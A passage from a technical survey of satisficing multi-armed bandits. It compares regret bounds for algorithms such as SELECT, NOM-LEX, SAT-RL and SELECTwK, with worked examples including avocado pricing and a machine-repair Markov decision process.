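The four-arm problem is the one where Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ also levelled off. Here the learner used SELECT-BoBW, a variant for finitely many arms, and reused data from earlier rounds. With Thompson sampling for the search, it had the lowest satisficing regret of all the methods. With UCB, it did about as well as Sat-UCB and slightly worse than Sat-UCB+. When $S$ was 1.5, which no arm could reach, both versions had lower standard regret than Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+.

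In the concave problem, an arm $x$ between 0 and 1 has a mean reward of $1 - 16(x - 0.25)^2$. Over 1,000 runs, SELECT had lower satisficing regret than the concave algorithm it used for its searches, and lower than Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ run on a grid of arms. The regret of the other three algorithms kept rising with the horizon, up to the maximum of 5,000 steps.

The grid explains part of the rise for the Sat-UCB methods. Feng and colleagues made it finer for longer horizons, because any fixed grid can miss all the good arms on some problem. At 5,000 steps it has about 140 points, and trying each of them once adds about 260 to satisficing regret. Trying every point adds so much on this problem because the mean at $x = 1$ is −8, far outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorems assume. In the conference paper, Feng and colleagues also note that these methods kept choosing arms just below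 the threshold.

In the Lipschitz problem, the mean has a single peak on a square and is close to zero over most of it. SELECT again had the lowest satisficing regret. With $S$ at 1.5, it also had the lowest standard regret, whereas on the concave problem it did slightly worse than Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+.

Even when the threshold was unattainable, SELECT had lower standard regret than the standard algorithm it relied on in both continuous problems. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because SELECT runs that algorithm for short periods at first. An algorithm set to run for 16 or 64 steps uses narrower confidence intervals and explores less than one set to run for 5,000. SELECT also spends many steps on each candidate, which is usually a fairly good arm.

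To test tail risk, Feng and colleagues ran SELECT and SELECT-LITE 10,000 times each on the four-arm problem, with 10,000 steps per run and Thompson sampling for the searches. Large losses were less common with SELECT-LITE at both $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.4$. Its average satisficing regret was only slightly higher than SELECT's and lower than that of Thompson sampling alone.

The setting $\zeta = 0.1$ gave the thinner tail, although in theory a larger $\zeta$ makes large losses disappear faster. Feng and colleagues explain that with $\zeta = 0.1$ the early searches quickly become long, so the learner usually finds a good arm within one or two rounds. Under the published schedule, the first three searches take 1, 512 and 19,683 steps, and the third is longer than the whole simulation. These runs are therefore weak evidence about the long-run behaviour that the theorem describes.

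### Pricing avocados

For a more realistic test, Feng and colleagues used 52 weeks of sales of organic avocados in the New York region in 2015. The weekly average price varied from \$1.65 to \$2.34, and sales from 9,205 to 25,675 avocados. They fitted a straight line to the data, so that expected weekly demand at price $p$ is

$$32{,}724 - 7{,}678\,p,$$

with random variation that has a standard deviation of 4,100. They then simulated a seller that starts without knowing this line and can charge anything from \$0 to \$4.

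They divide all quantities by 4,100 and set the threshold $S$ at 8, which corresponds to revenue of \$32,800 a week. The best price in the model, about \$2.13, brings in about \$34,900, so the threshold is 94% of the maximum. Any price from about \$1.61 to \$2.65 meets the threshold.

SELECT used LinUCB, a standard algorithm for rewards that are a weighted sum of known quantities, here the price and its square. SELECT's satisficing regret levelled off after about 3,000 steps and was lower than that of LinUCB alone, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+, none of which levelled off within 8,000 steps. With an unattainable threshold of 10, SELECT had slightly lower standard regret than LinUCB and much lower than Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+.

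The comparison favours SELECT, because it was the only method that used both the threshold and the form of the demand curve. LinUCB ignores the threshold, and the Sat-UCB methods treated the prices as points on a grid without using the demand curve's linear form. At one price change a week, as in the data, 3,000 steps would take about 58 years.

Every weekly average price in the original data already met this standard. In the model, a seller that stayed within its usual price range would have no satisficing regret. The learner had to search only because it started with no past sales data and could choose prices as extreme as \$0 and \$4.

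## How the loss depends on the distances to the threshold, 2021–2026

The bound for Simple-Sat depends on the satisficing gap, which is the distance from $S$ down to each bad arm, and the exceeding gap, which is the distance from $S$ up to the best arm. Moving $S$ in the two-arm example (means of 0.7 and 0.5, noise of variance 1) changes both gaps. At $S = 0.6$ the bound is about 40. At $S = 0.51$ it is about 201, because the bad arm misses the threshold by only 0.01. At $S = 0.69$ it is about 3,811, because the best arm exceeds the threshold by only 0.01.

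The bound varies by a factor of almost a hundred across the three cases, which is odd because the arms are equally easy to tell apart in all of them. Michel and colleagues left open whether the part of the bound that contains the exceeding gap is necessary.

Simple-Sat's loss does grow as the exceeding gap shrinks. While the good arm's average is below $S$, Simple-Sat tries that arm again only through a random pick. With Gaussian noise and an exceeding gap of 0.01, the average is expected to be below $S$ after about $1/(2 \times 0.01^2) = 5{,}000$ of the arm's tries. The poor arm gets as many random picks as the good one, and each pick of the poor arm adds 0.19 to satisficing regret, so Simple-Sat loses about 950 this way in the long run. A better algorithm might avoid this loss.

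### A bound without the exceeding gap

Hüyük and Tekin, in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, had already found such an algorithm, NOM-LEX. It applies Garivier and colleagues' rule for a known best mean, with $S$ in place of that mean. An arm is a candidate while its average is above $S$ minus a tolerance that shrinks as the learner tries the arm, and if there are no candidates, the learner takes every arm once. If some arm's mean is at least $S$, the expected satisficing regret is at most

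$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<S}\left(\Bigl(\frac{\pi^2}{6}+1\Bigr)\Delta_i^S + \frac{36}{\Delta_i^S}\ln\frac{17}{\Delta_i^S}\right),$$

where $\Delta_i^S = S - \mu_i$ is the arm's satisficing gap.

The exceeding gap is missing because NOM-LEX allows a tolerance below the threshold. Simple-Sat rejects a good arm whenever its observed average is below $S$, which happens about half the time if the arm's mean is barely above $S$. NOM-LEX rejects it only if the average is below $S$ by more than the tolerance. As under Garivier and colleagues' rule, the expected number of false rejections that lead to a round of all the arms is less than two, even if the good arm's mean is exactly $S$.

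A bad arm also remains a candidate until the tolerance is smaller than the arm's satisficing gap, and most of the bound comes from this. If every average equalled the true mean, the poor arm in the example would stay a candidate for about 730 tries at $S = 0.69$, about 3,230 at $S = 0.6$ and about 527,000 at $S = 0.51$. The table shows these numbers multiplied by the shortfall per try, with Simple-Sat for comparison.

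| Threshold | Simple-Sat, proved bound | Simple-Sat, bound for Gaussian noise | NOM-LEX, proved bound | NOM-LEX, noise-free estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 201 | 50 | 26,778 | 5,270 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 10 | 1,849 | 323 |
| 0.69 | 3,811 | 953 | 852 | 139 |

NOM-LEX does much better when the good arm barely meets the threshold, and much worse when the poor arm barely misses it. Its bound is still finite, at about 800, when the threshold equals the best mean ($S = 0.7$).

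Hüyük and Tekin designed the rule for a learner with several objectives, each with its own threshold, like Simon's job-seeker with one minimum for salary and another for climate. An arm is a candidate only if it passes the test for every objective, so a bad arm's largest shortfall limits how long it stays a candidate. Suppose an arm misses the first threshold by 0.01 and the second by 0.3. The first objective alone would give the bound of 26,778. With both objectives, the learner takes the arm at most about 1,600 times in expectation while it is a candidate, which adds at most about 16 to the regret in the first objective.

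In simulations with three arms and two objectives, Hüyük and Tekin tested NOM-LEX with thresholds at different distances below the best arm's means. They report lower regret when the thresholds were closer to those means. This fits their bound but is the opposite of what the Simple-Sat bound would suggest. However, they measured this regret against the best arm rather than the thresholds.

### Bounds that use only the exceeding gap

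SELECT, which draws a candidate from a standard algorithm's choices and then tests it, has a bound that depends on the exceeding gap instead. With $K$ arms, a good standard algorithm has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The general formula of Feng and colleagues then gives a satisficing regret of order

$$\frac{K}{\Delta_S^*},$$

apart from logarithms. Bad arms just below $S$ do not affect this bound, but it becomes large if the best arm is only just above $S$.

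Feng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $K/\Delta_S^*$, which improves on the $1/\Delta_S^*$ in their conference paper. The proof uses a hard problem in which one arm, unknown to the learner, has a mean of $1/2 + 2\Delta$, the other arms have a mean of $1/2$, and the threshold is $1/2 + \Delta$.

With $K = 20$ arms and a threshold $S$ of 0.55, suppose the good arm has a mean of 0.6 and the others have 0.5, so every mean is $\Delta = 0.05$ from the threshold. The learner needs about $1/\Delta^2 = 400$ tries of an arm to tell whether it is the good one. Each try of a bad arm adds 0.05 to the loss, so each bad arm it checks adds about 20. A learner that checks the arms in random order goes through about half of them before it finds the good one, so the total loss is $K/\Delta = 400$ up to a constant factor.

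This result is consistent with NOM-LEX's bound, which can stay small when the exceeding gap is tiny. In the hard problem, every bad arm is also exactly $\Delta$ below the threshold, so a bound that depends on the satisficing gap would be of order $K/\Delta$. The result shows that no algorithm can beat $K/\Delta_S^*$ on every problem with a given exceeding gap, but it leaves open what happens when the bad arms are much further from $S$.

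The lower bound of Michel and colleagues has the same limitation. They derived it from Bubeck and colleagues' result for a learner that knows the best mean and the gap, and it is a sum of $c/\Delta_i^S$ over the bad arms, for some constant $c$. It matches the upper bound for Simple-Sat when the two gaps are equal. A problem with equal gaps can be used to show that some loss is unavoidable, but not which distance causes it.

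Feng and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of arms, SELECT-BoBW ("best of both worlds") does at least as well as both SELECT's bound, which depends on the exceeding gap, and earlier bounds, which depend on the satisficing gap. They also tested it against Thompson sampling and earlier satisficing algorithms on problems with many different pairs of gaps, and it had the best results for most pairs.

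### The distance between two arms

For two arms, the distance between them may be the more natural measure. Rouyer, Ortner and Auer (2024), in *Understanding the Gaps in Satisficing Bandits*, took up the question in a poster at a reinforcement-learning workshop in Toulouse. Ortner, in *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, a research proposal from around the same time, gives the new upper bound as being of order

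$$\frac{\ln(1/\Delta_S^*)}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance from the good arm down to the bad one. The exceeding gap now appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the logarithm, whereas it multiplies the last term of the Simple-Sat bound by a hundred even if the satisficing gap stays the same.

The next table compares the five bounds on the two-arm example. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the numbers show how each bound changes with the threshold but do not predict actual losses.

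| Algorithm or result | Size of the bound | $S = 0.51$ | $S = 0.60$ | $S = 0.69$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-Sat | $\sum_i \bigl(1/\Delta_i^S + \Delta_i^S/(\Delta_S^*)^2\bigr)$ | 100 | 20 | 1,905 |
| NOM-LEX | $\sum_i \ln(1/\Delta_i^S)/\Delta_i^S$ | 100 | 10 | 5.3 |
| SELECT | $K/\Delta_S^*$ | 10.5 | 20 | 200 |
| SELECT-BoBW | the smaller of the two bounds above | 10.5 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Two-arm result | $\ln(1/\Delta_S^*)/\Delta$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

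The last two rows are close to each other, and this is no accident. With two arms, the distance between them is the sum of the satisficing gap $a$ and the exceeding gap $b$, and

$$\frac12\min\left\{\frac1a,\frac1b\right\} \;\le\; \frac{1}{a+b} \;\le\; \min\left\{\frac1a,\frac1b\right\}.$$

A bound of $1/\Delta$ and a bound that takes the smaller of $1/a$ and $1/b$ differ by a factor of at most two. The larger of the two gaps therefore determines the size of the constant, apart from logarithms. A few tries are enough to reject a poor arm far below $S$ or to accept a good arm far above it. In the second case, the learner never has to decide whether the poor arm narrowly misses $S$.

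### A conflict between two bounds

Ortner also expected to prove a matching lower bound for two arms, of order

$$\frac{\ln(\Delta/\Delta_S^*)}{\Delta}.$$

Ignoring constants, this comes to 0.26 at $S = 0.51$, 3.5 at $S = 0.6$ and 15 at $S = 0.69$. Even a long series of mistakes adds little regret when $S$ is close to the poor arm's mean, but the loss grows as $S$ approaches the good arm's mean, even though the arms are still 0.2 apart.

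But NOM-LEX's bound doesn't grow as the good arm's mean comes down towards $S$. If the poor arm stays 0.2 below $S$, the bound stays at about 800. The conjectured lower bound rises by about 11.5, times some constant, each time the good arm's gap above $S$ becomes ten times smaller, so it grows without limit. The two bounds would cross only at an extremely small gap, but NOM-LEX's bound and a lower bound that applies to every learner cannot both hold. Ortner acknowledged the contradiction but had not resolved it when writing the proposal.

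*Understanding the Gaps in Satisficing Bandits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers a learner that doesn't know whether any arm meets the threshold and should look for the best arm if none does. The paper proves that learning is harder when arms are close to the threshold, even if they are easy to distinguish from one another. It also presents an algorithm that adapts almost optimally to such problems.

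NOM-LEX's proof is short and appears to be sound. Any lower bound that grows without limit as the exceeding gap shrinks must therefore include an extra requirement that excludes NOM-LEX, such as good performance on a mirror-image problem.

Suppose the threshold $S$ is 0.69 and the two arms have means of 0.70 and 0.50. Reflecting both means about the threshold gives a second problem, with means of 0.68 and 0.88, where only the second arm meets the threshold. Even after 10,000 tries of the first arm, the standard error of its average is 0.01, so 0.70 and 0.68 are only two standard errors apart. A learner that stays with the first arm for 10,000 steps loses nothing in the first problem and 100 in the second.

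To keep its expected loss in the mirror-image problem to only about 5, which is $1/\Delta$, the learner can have a run like that only about 5% of the time. To make such runs this rare, it must try the second arm often enough to tell whether its mean is 0.88 or 0.50. In the first problem, each of those tries adds 0.19 to satisficing regret.

If $S$ is 0.699, the first arm's mean is 0.700 in one problem and 0.698 in the other, and the learner needs about a million tries to tell the problems apart as well as before. Staying with the arm for that long would add 1,000 to the loss in the mirror-image problem, so the learner can do it only about 0.5% of the time if its average loss is to stay low. Making this mistake ten times rarer takes about 29 more tries of the second arm, which add about 6 to the loss in the first problem. The loss rises by about the same amount each time the exceeding gap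 shrinks tenfold, so it grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta_S^*$, as Ortner conjectured.

NOM-LEX avoids this loss, but it does badly when a bad arm's mean is just below $S$. With $S = 0.69$, an arm with a mean of 0.68 remains a candidate for about 527,000 tries, which would add about 5,270 to satisficing regret. The argument shows that a learner can't both keep its regret bounded as the best arm's mean approaches $S$ and keep its regret low when a bad arm narrowly misses $S$. The upper bounds in the table are consistent with this, because the two-arm result includes a logarithm of the exceeding gap.

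Another possible explanation is that NOM-LEX assumes an attainable threshold. With $S = 0.71$, it rejects the good arm after about 527,000 tries and then alternates between the two arms, so its standard regret grows by 0.1 per step. A lower bound wouldn't apply to NOM-LEX if it covered only learners that must also have low standard regret when the threshold is unattainable.

That requirement alone does not seem to be enough. Suppose NOM-LEX used UCB1 whenever it had no candidates, instead of taking every arm once. If neither of two arms met the threshold, both would eventually fail the test, and UCB1 would keep standard regret logarithmic. If the good arm met the threshold, it would fail the test with probability at most $1/n^2$ after $n$ tries, and the learner would use UCB1 only while it was failing. The number of times UCB1 took the poor arm would depend on the logarithm of the step at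 which the last failure occurs, and that logarithm has a bounded expected value for any exceeding gap. This modified algorithm should therefore do well when $S$ is unattainable and still have a satisficing regret that doesn't grow as the best mean approaches $S$. Its weakness would again be a poor arm just below the threshold.

### More than two arms

With many arms, even the smaller of the two totals can be needlessly large, because each may be large for a different reason. Suppose $S$ is 0.6 and there are 101 arms, one with a mean of 0.61, one with a mean of 0.5999, and 99 with a mean of 0.1. Without constants and logarithms, $K/\Delta_S^*$ is 10,100, because the small exceeding gap is applied to all 101 arms. The sum of $1/\Delta_i^S$ is about 10,200, almost all of it from the arm with a mean of 0.5999.

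Neither figure describes the problem well. A learner can reject the 99 hopeless arms after a few tries each, and playing the near-miss arm adds only 0.0001 to the loss per step. If each bad arm added about 1 divided by its distance from the best arm, as in the two-arm result, the total loss would be about 290.

Ortner calls extending the two-arm bounds to any number of arms "not quite straightforward". One difficulty is that the learner has to divide its tests among many arms that might be good enough, whereas with two arms it can only switch to the other one. Better parameters and lower bounds are among the 2025–2027 goals of the project that followed the proposal, according to Montanuniversität Leoben's project page, *From Satisficing to Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*.

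## Decisions with changing states or limited budgets, 2023–2026

In an ordinary bandit problem, a poor choice lowers the current reward but leaves later options unchanged. Many real choices also affect later rewards or options. For example, a machine that runs without maintenance earns less next week, and a shop that sells its stock cheaply in June may have nothing left in August. Researchers have extended satisficing regret to both kinds of problem, the first with changing states and the second with limited budgets. In both, the rules that produce rewards stay fixed, unlike in an environment that changes by itself.

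### Scoring policies instead of single actions

The standard model for the machine is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner sees its current state, picks an action, receives a noisy reward and moves to the next state. The mean reward and the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns one action to each state. A bandit problem is the special case with a single state, where choosing a policy means choosing an arm.

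Suppose a machine is either fresh or worn. Using it earns 0.9 on average when it is fresh and 0.35 when it is worn, and leaves it worn either way. A repair earns nothing and makes it fresh. A learner that never repairs the machine earns 0.35 per step in the long run, while one that repairs it after every use alternates between earning 0.9 and 0, an average of 0.45.

With a threshold $S$ of 0.4, only the second policy is good enough. But if satisficing regret compared each action with $S$, as it does in bandits, every repair would fall short by 0.4, averaging 0.2 per step. Never repairing would fall short by only 0.05 per step, so the worse policy would have the lower regret. Michel points out that some processes have satisfactory policies but no policy that avoids unsatisfactory actions, and this machine is one of them.

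Hajiabolhassan and Ortner therefore score the policy. Its long-run average reward is

$$\rho_\pi = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ under policy $\pi$. If the learner follows policy $\pi_k$ for $L_k$ steps before it changes to another, its satisficing regret is

$$\sum_k L_k \max\{S - \rho_{\pi_k},\, 0\}.$$

A surplus in one state can now offset a shortfall in another if both occur under the same policy, but a good policy this month still does not make up for a bad one last month.

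This score makes sense only if the learner stays with each policy for a while, because a policy's long-run average is a poor guide to its first few steps. While the learner explores without following a fixed policy, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner count each step as a loss of 1, the highest possible reward. They also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so no mistake can trap it permanently.

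### Policies share their parts

Simple-Sat could in principle treat each policy as an arm, but a process with $M$ states and $A$ actions has $A^M$ policies, or 1,048,576 for ten states and four actions. If the satisficing and exceeding gaps were both 0.1, Simple-Sat's bound would allow about 400 tries of every bad policy, or about 420 million in all. Michel rejects this approach because it ignores the overlap between policies. Two policies that differ in one state use the same actions everywhere else, so rewards collected under one also help to judge the other.

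His own bound covers the case where each action always leads to the same next state. The learner maps the process first and then needs to estimate only the rewards. It follows the best policy according to its estimates if that policy appears to meet $S$, and otherwise samples every action in every state again. With noise of variance 1, the expected number of steps under unsatisfactory policies is at most

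$$M^2 A\left(1 + \frac{2MA}{\Delta_S^2} + \frac{2}{(\Delta_S^*)^2}\right),$$

where the two gaps now refer to the average rewards of policies. For ten states and four actions, this is about 3.3 million.

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner handle random transitions with an algorithm called SAT-RL. The learner has to estimate the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Try every action in every state at least $M + 1$ times, and make sure that the estimated process connects all the states.
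2. Compute the policy with the highest average reward in the estimated process.
3. If that average is at least $S$, follow the policy until the learner has visited every state that the policy keeps returning to. Then go back to step 2 with the new data.
4. If the average is below $S$, collect another $M$ samples of every action in every state, and go back to step 2.

The proof has to limit how often the learner follows a bad policy that looks good. For Simple-Sat, the learner could choose a bad arm at most once on the strength of its first $n$ rewards. The same idea works here for the $MA$ state-action pairs. If the learner has tried the least-tried pair among those a policy keeps using $f$ times, following the policy adds at least one more try of that pair. For each value of $f$, this can therefore happen at most once per pair, or $MA$ times in all. With ten states and four actions, the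 limit is 40, even though there are more than a million policies.

Once the learner has tried every pair in a policy often enough, it is very unlikely to misjudge that policy. The number of tries that the proof requires is

$$\theta = \frac{4M(D_W+1)^2}{\Delta_S^2}\,\ln\frac{8M(D_W+1)^2}{\Delta_S^2},$$

rounded up. The new quantity $D_W$ measures how slowly a policy can move between states.

### How slow policies enter the constant

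The diameter $D$ of a process is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. The worst-case diameter $D_W$ is the largest expected number of steps between any two states under any policy, leaving out pairs for which that number is infinite.

Small errors in the transition probabilities can add up when travel times are long. If a policy takes 100 steps to get from one part of the process to another, a slight mistake about where each step leads can badly distort the estimate of its average reward. Even when every estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the learner may overrate a policy by $\varepsilon(D_W + 1)$.

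If the best policy's average reward is above $S$, the expected satisficing regret of SAT-RL is at most of order

$$\frac{A M^2 D^{7/2}}{(\Delta_S^*)^2} + \frac{\Delta_{\max}\, A M^2 D_W^3}{\Delta_S^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a further term that is usually negligible. Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest shortfall of any policy. The horizon does not appear, so satisficing regret stays constant. The second term comes from bad policies that look good. There are at most about $MA\theta$ periods in which this happens, and each lasts roughly $D_W$ steps, which is how the third power arises. The first term comes from the extra sampling in step 4.

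These constants are very large even for small problems. For the machine, both gaps are 0.05 and $D_W$ is 1. The proof then requires about 130,000 tries of each pair, and its bound on the regret from bad policies that look good is about 560,000. A learner that never repaired the machine would take 11 million steps to accumulate that much regret. Michel's bound is much lower, at about 32,000 unsatisfactory steps, because it assumes that each action always has the same effect, as is true here.

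Slow policies can inflate the guarantee even if the learner would rarely use them. Suppose the machine also has a cheap repair that works only 1% of the time. The diameter is still 1, because the learner can use the proper repair, but $D_W$ rises to 100 and $D_W^3$ to a million. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think $D_W$ should appear with a smaller power and that the ordinary diameter should generally replace it. Their lower bound is only of order $AM/\Delta_S$, or 80 for the original machine, ignoring the constant factor.

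Ortner says the extra quantities in these bounds are mainly mixing times, which measure how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern of visits to the states. He says some dependence on travel time seems natural, since the diameter also appears in lower bounds on standard regret, but it is unclear whether satisficing regret must depend on mixing times at all.

SAT-RL satisfices only when it evaluates a policy. It still finds each policy by computing the best one for the estimated process. Simon's chess player, by contrast, stopped calculating at the first winning line. Ortner notes that computing a policy that is merely good enough could be much faster in a large process, though the regret guarantee would then be weaker. Nobody has yet worked out that trade-off.

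### When no policy is good enough

If no policy reaches $S$, SAT-RL keeps sampling every action indefinitely. A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, instead explores with UCRL2, a 2010 method that extends the idea behind UCB1 to Markov decision processes. SAT-UCRL schedules each round of exploration to be eight times as long as the one before.

SAT-UCRL keeps satisficing regret constant if the best average reward exceeds $S$. Otherwise satisficing regret can grow linearly, and the guarantee is for standard regret, which is at most of order

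$$\frac{A M^2 D^2 \ln T}{\Delta_g}$$

plus terms that do not grow with $T$, some of which again contain mixing times. Here $\Delta_g$ is the distance from the best policy's average reward down to the next-best. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner also give a bound of order $DM\sqrt{AT\ln T}$, which does not depend on that distance. For the machine, with a threshold of 0.5 that no policy can reach, its main term is about 515,000 after a million steps. The learner could lose at most about 450,000 in that time by earning nothing at all, so the bound becomes informative only over longer horizons.

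| Position of $S$ | Satisficing regret of SAT-UCRL | Standard regret of SAT-UCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Between the best and second-best policies | Constant | Constant |
| At or below the second-best policy | Constant | May grow linearly |
| Exactly at the best policy | No constant guarantee | At most logarithmic in the long run |
| Above the best policy | Linear for any learner | At most logarithmic in the long run |

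The third row probably reflects a weakness of the algorithm rather than the problem. A tolerance below the threshold solves this case for bandits, and Hajiabolhassan and Ortner expect that a different approach could solve it for Markov decision processes too. Their paper is purely theoretical, with no simulations to show how far actual losses lie below the bounds.

### When each choice uses up a budget

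In 2026, Feng and colleagues studied bandits with knapsacks, named after the puzzle of packing the most value into a bag of limited size. The learner starts with a budget $B$ of some resource, such as stock or computing time, and knows the horizon $T$. Trying an arm yields a random reward and uses a random amount of the resource. When the budget runs out, the learner can take only the null arm, which yields no reward and uses no resources. There may be several resources, each with its own budget.

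At each step the learner chooses a mixture, meaning a probability for each arm, and then draws an arm from it. If a mixture has mean reward $r(\pi)$ and mean consumption $c(\pi)$, the benchmark is

$$Z^* = \max_\pi\, r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(\pi) \le B/T.$$

A threshold is attainable if $S \le Z^*$. Satisficing regret compares $S$ with the mixture's mean reward, not with the mean of the arm the learner draws.

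Suppose the threshold is $S = 1/4$, the budget is $T/2$ units, and one arm always earns 1 and uses one unit. The learner can use this arm at only half the steps and has to take the null arm at the others. Choosing between the two with a fair coin gives a mean reward of 1/2 within the budget. If regret counted each arm separately, every use of the null arm would add 1/4, and every learner's regret would be at least $T/8$. Feng and colleagues score mixtures of arms for this reason.

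A good arm can therefore offset a bad one within a mixture, but not across steps. Feng and colleagues describe a learner that takes the null arm at every odd step and the good arm at every even step. It earns $T/2$ in total, which equals the benchmark, so its standard regret is zero, but its satisficing regret is $T/8$, or 1,250 after 10,000 steps. Unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, a single choice can beat the benchmark here. The good arm earns twice the benchmark at every even step, and in standard regret that surplus cancels the shortfalls at odd steps.

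Both learners take the null arm about half the time and earn about the same, but the coin-flipper has almost no satisficing regret while the other learner has 1,250. This difference is hard to justify, since users of a cloud service would hardly prefer random outages to scheduled ones. The problem disappears in some applications. Feng and colleagues note that their results carry over to single arms under certain conditions on the arms and rewards, as in some pricing problems, where one intermediate price can replace a mixture.

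Even the coin-flipper has some regret, because its budget may run out early. Over 10,000 steps it would use 5,000 units on average, with a standard deviation of 50. In about half of all runs, the budget runs out before the end. On average, it spends about 40 steps without any budget, which adds about 10 to satisficing regret. Over a million steps, the added regret is about 100. So a learner that knows a satisficing mixture from the start, and uses only that mixture until its budget runs out, still has regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

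### How SELECTwK protects the budget

SELECTwK follows the same plan as SELECT, which searches with a standard algorithm and then tests a candidate. The learner first sets aside part of each budget as a reserve and plans with the rest, $B'$. In each round it then does the following:

1. Run a standard knapsack algorithm for $t_i$ steps, with a proportional share of $B'$.
2. Average all the mixtures that this algorithm chose, and add some weight on the null arm. The result is the candidate.
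3. Use the candidate $T_i$ times to collect data.
4. Keep using it while the lower confidence bound on its reward is at least $S$ and the upper confidence bound on its consumption is at most $B'/T$ for every resource. If either test fails, start the next round.

SELECT picks one of the search algorithm's choices at random, which can fail when there is a budget. If the search alternates between the good arm and the null arm, SELECT may draw the good arm, which uses the budget twice as fast as planned, or the null arm, which earns nothing. Averaging the choices instead gives a policy that plays each arm with probability 1/2, which meets both the budget and the reward threshold.

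The extra weight on the null arm addresses two problems. The search algorithm keeps its actual consumption within budget, but possibly only by luck, in which case the average mixture would exceed the budget in the long run. A candidate that only just stays within budget would also often fail the consumption test by chance. The weight shrinks from round to round, so it reduces the reward by less and less.

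The reserve deals with the coin-flipper's problem. It is large enough that the budget lasts to the end with probability at least $1 - 1/T$, so early depletion adds at most 1 to expected regret. When the search algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the reserve for a single resource is

$$10\sqrt{T \ln(2T^2)}.$$

In the coin example, this is about 4,370 of the 5,000 units for a horizon of 10,000 steps, and about 53,200 of 500,000 for a million steps. The published constants therefore suit only very long horizons.

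### Two constant bounds

The proof for SELECT used the fact that no run of a standard algorithm beats the benchmark, so low average regret means that most runs are good. With a budget, some runs do beat the benchmark, and their gains could offset very bad runs in the average. Feng and colleagues show that this effect is limited. A run can beat the benchmark overall only if its mixtures are expected to exceed the budget but its actual consumption happens to be lower. Over $t$ steps, the average gain from such luck is only about $\sqrt{t}$, so the search still tends to produce good candidates.

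Suppose the search algorithm's standard regret is at most about $C\sqrt{t}$, and the budget grows in proportion to the horizon. If $S$ is below the benchmark by $\Delta_S^* = Z^* - S$, the expected satisficing regret of SELECTwK is at most of order

$$\frac{C^3}{(\Delta_S^*)^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. SELECT's bound without a budget is $C^2/\Delta_S^*$. The new one is worse because the search itself may behave like the alternating learner, with low standard regret and a shortfall at every other step.

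The better bound holds again if the search algorithm meets a stricter condition. The sum of its shortfalls below the benchmark at each step, with no gains offsetting them, must also be at most about $C\sqrt{t}$. Feng and colleagues prove that an existing algorithm for finitely many arms and one that sets prices on a continuous scale both meet this condition. For $K$ arms and $d$ resources, the bound is then of order $dK/\Delta_S^*$. They don't prove the condition for a widely used pricing method based on Thompson sampling, for which the bound is $K^{3/2}/(\Delta_S^*)^2$. With ten prices, one product and a gap of 0.1, the two expressions equal 100 and about 3,160.

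If the threshold is unattainable, SELECTwK's standard regret grows at roughly the same rate as that of the search algorithm.

### Selling a limited stock

Feng and colleagues tested SELECTwK on a seller with ten possible prices, from 1 to 10, and one potential buyer per step. At price $p$, the buyer accepts with probability $1 - 0.1p$, which the seller does not know at the start. Without a limit on stock, the best price is 5, which brings in 2.5 per step on average. They ran the test 1,000 times at each horizon, with horizons from 500 to 6,000 steps. They used Thompson sampling both for SELECTwK's searches and as the method it was compared against.

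| Stock per step | Best revenue per step | SELECTwK's satisficing regret flat after | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5, at price 5 | 500 steps | Kept rising |
| 0.4 | 2.4, at price 6 | 1,000 steps | Kept rising |

The threshold in both cases was 1. With an unattainable threshold of 5, SELECTwK also had lower standard regret than Thompson sampling. Feng and colleagues attribute this to SELECTwK repeatedly using each candidate price, which is often close to the best price, while Thompson sampling keeps exploring.

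A threshold of 1 is very easy to meet, since seven of the ten prices bring in more than that on average. Because the definition applies to mixtures of prices, a seller that picked a price at random at every step would average 1.65 in revenue and sell 0.45 units per step. With a stock of 0.6 units per step, this seller would have practically no satisficing regret without learning anything. A threshold of 2.3 would have been a much better test.

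The simulated seller also can't have used the published constants. With a stock of 0.4 per step, the prescribed reserve would exceed the whole stock at every horizon tested, and with 0.6 it would exceed it at horizons up to 4,500 steps. The results suggest that SELECTwK can work well with smaller safety margins, but the theorem does not cover those.

### Choosing combinations

In the radio network studied by Özyıldırım and colleagues, the learner picks a combination of settings for all users at once, and these combinations share parts, as policies in a Markov decision process do. Their main simulation has 15 users, three stations with 120 beams each, and four data rates. That gives about $10^{47}$ combinations but only 21,600 success rates to estimate, one for each choice of beam and data rate for each user.

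The constant bound on satisficing regret has three terms. Two are sums over these separate options rather than over the combinations. The third comes from the periods of Thompson sampling and may grow exponentially with the number of users.

The threshold applies to the average throughput per user, so a network could meet its target at every step while leaving one user with almost nothing. Özyıldırım and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the throughput is spread and what share of users reach the target individually.

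## Why a changing environment brings back growing loss, 2026

So far, each arm or policy has kept the same reward distribution. Suppose the two arms of the earlier example (means of 0.7 and 0.5, noise of variance 1, $S = 0.6$) swap means after a learner using Simple-Sat has spent 10,000 steps on the good arm. Simple-Sat evaluates an arm by the average of all its past rewards, and the formerly good arm's average is still close to 0.7. That average takes about 10,000 more steps at a mean of 0.5 to fall to 0.6, which adds about 1,000 to satisficing regret. If the swap comes halfway through a horizon of $T$ steps, the learner stays with the wrong arm almost to the end, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

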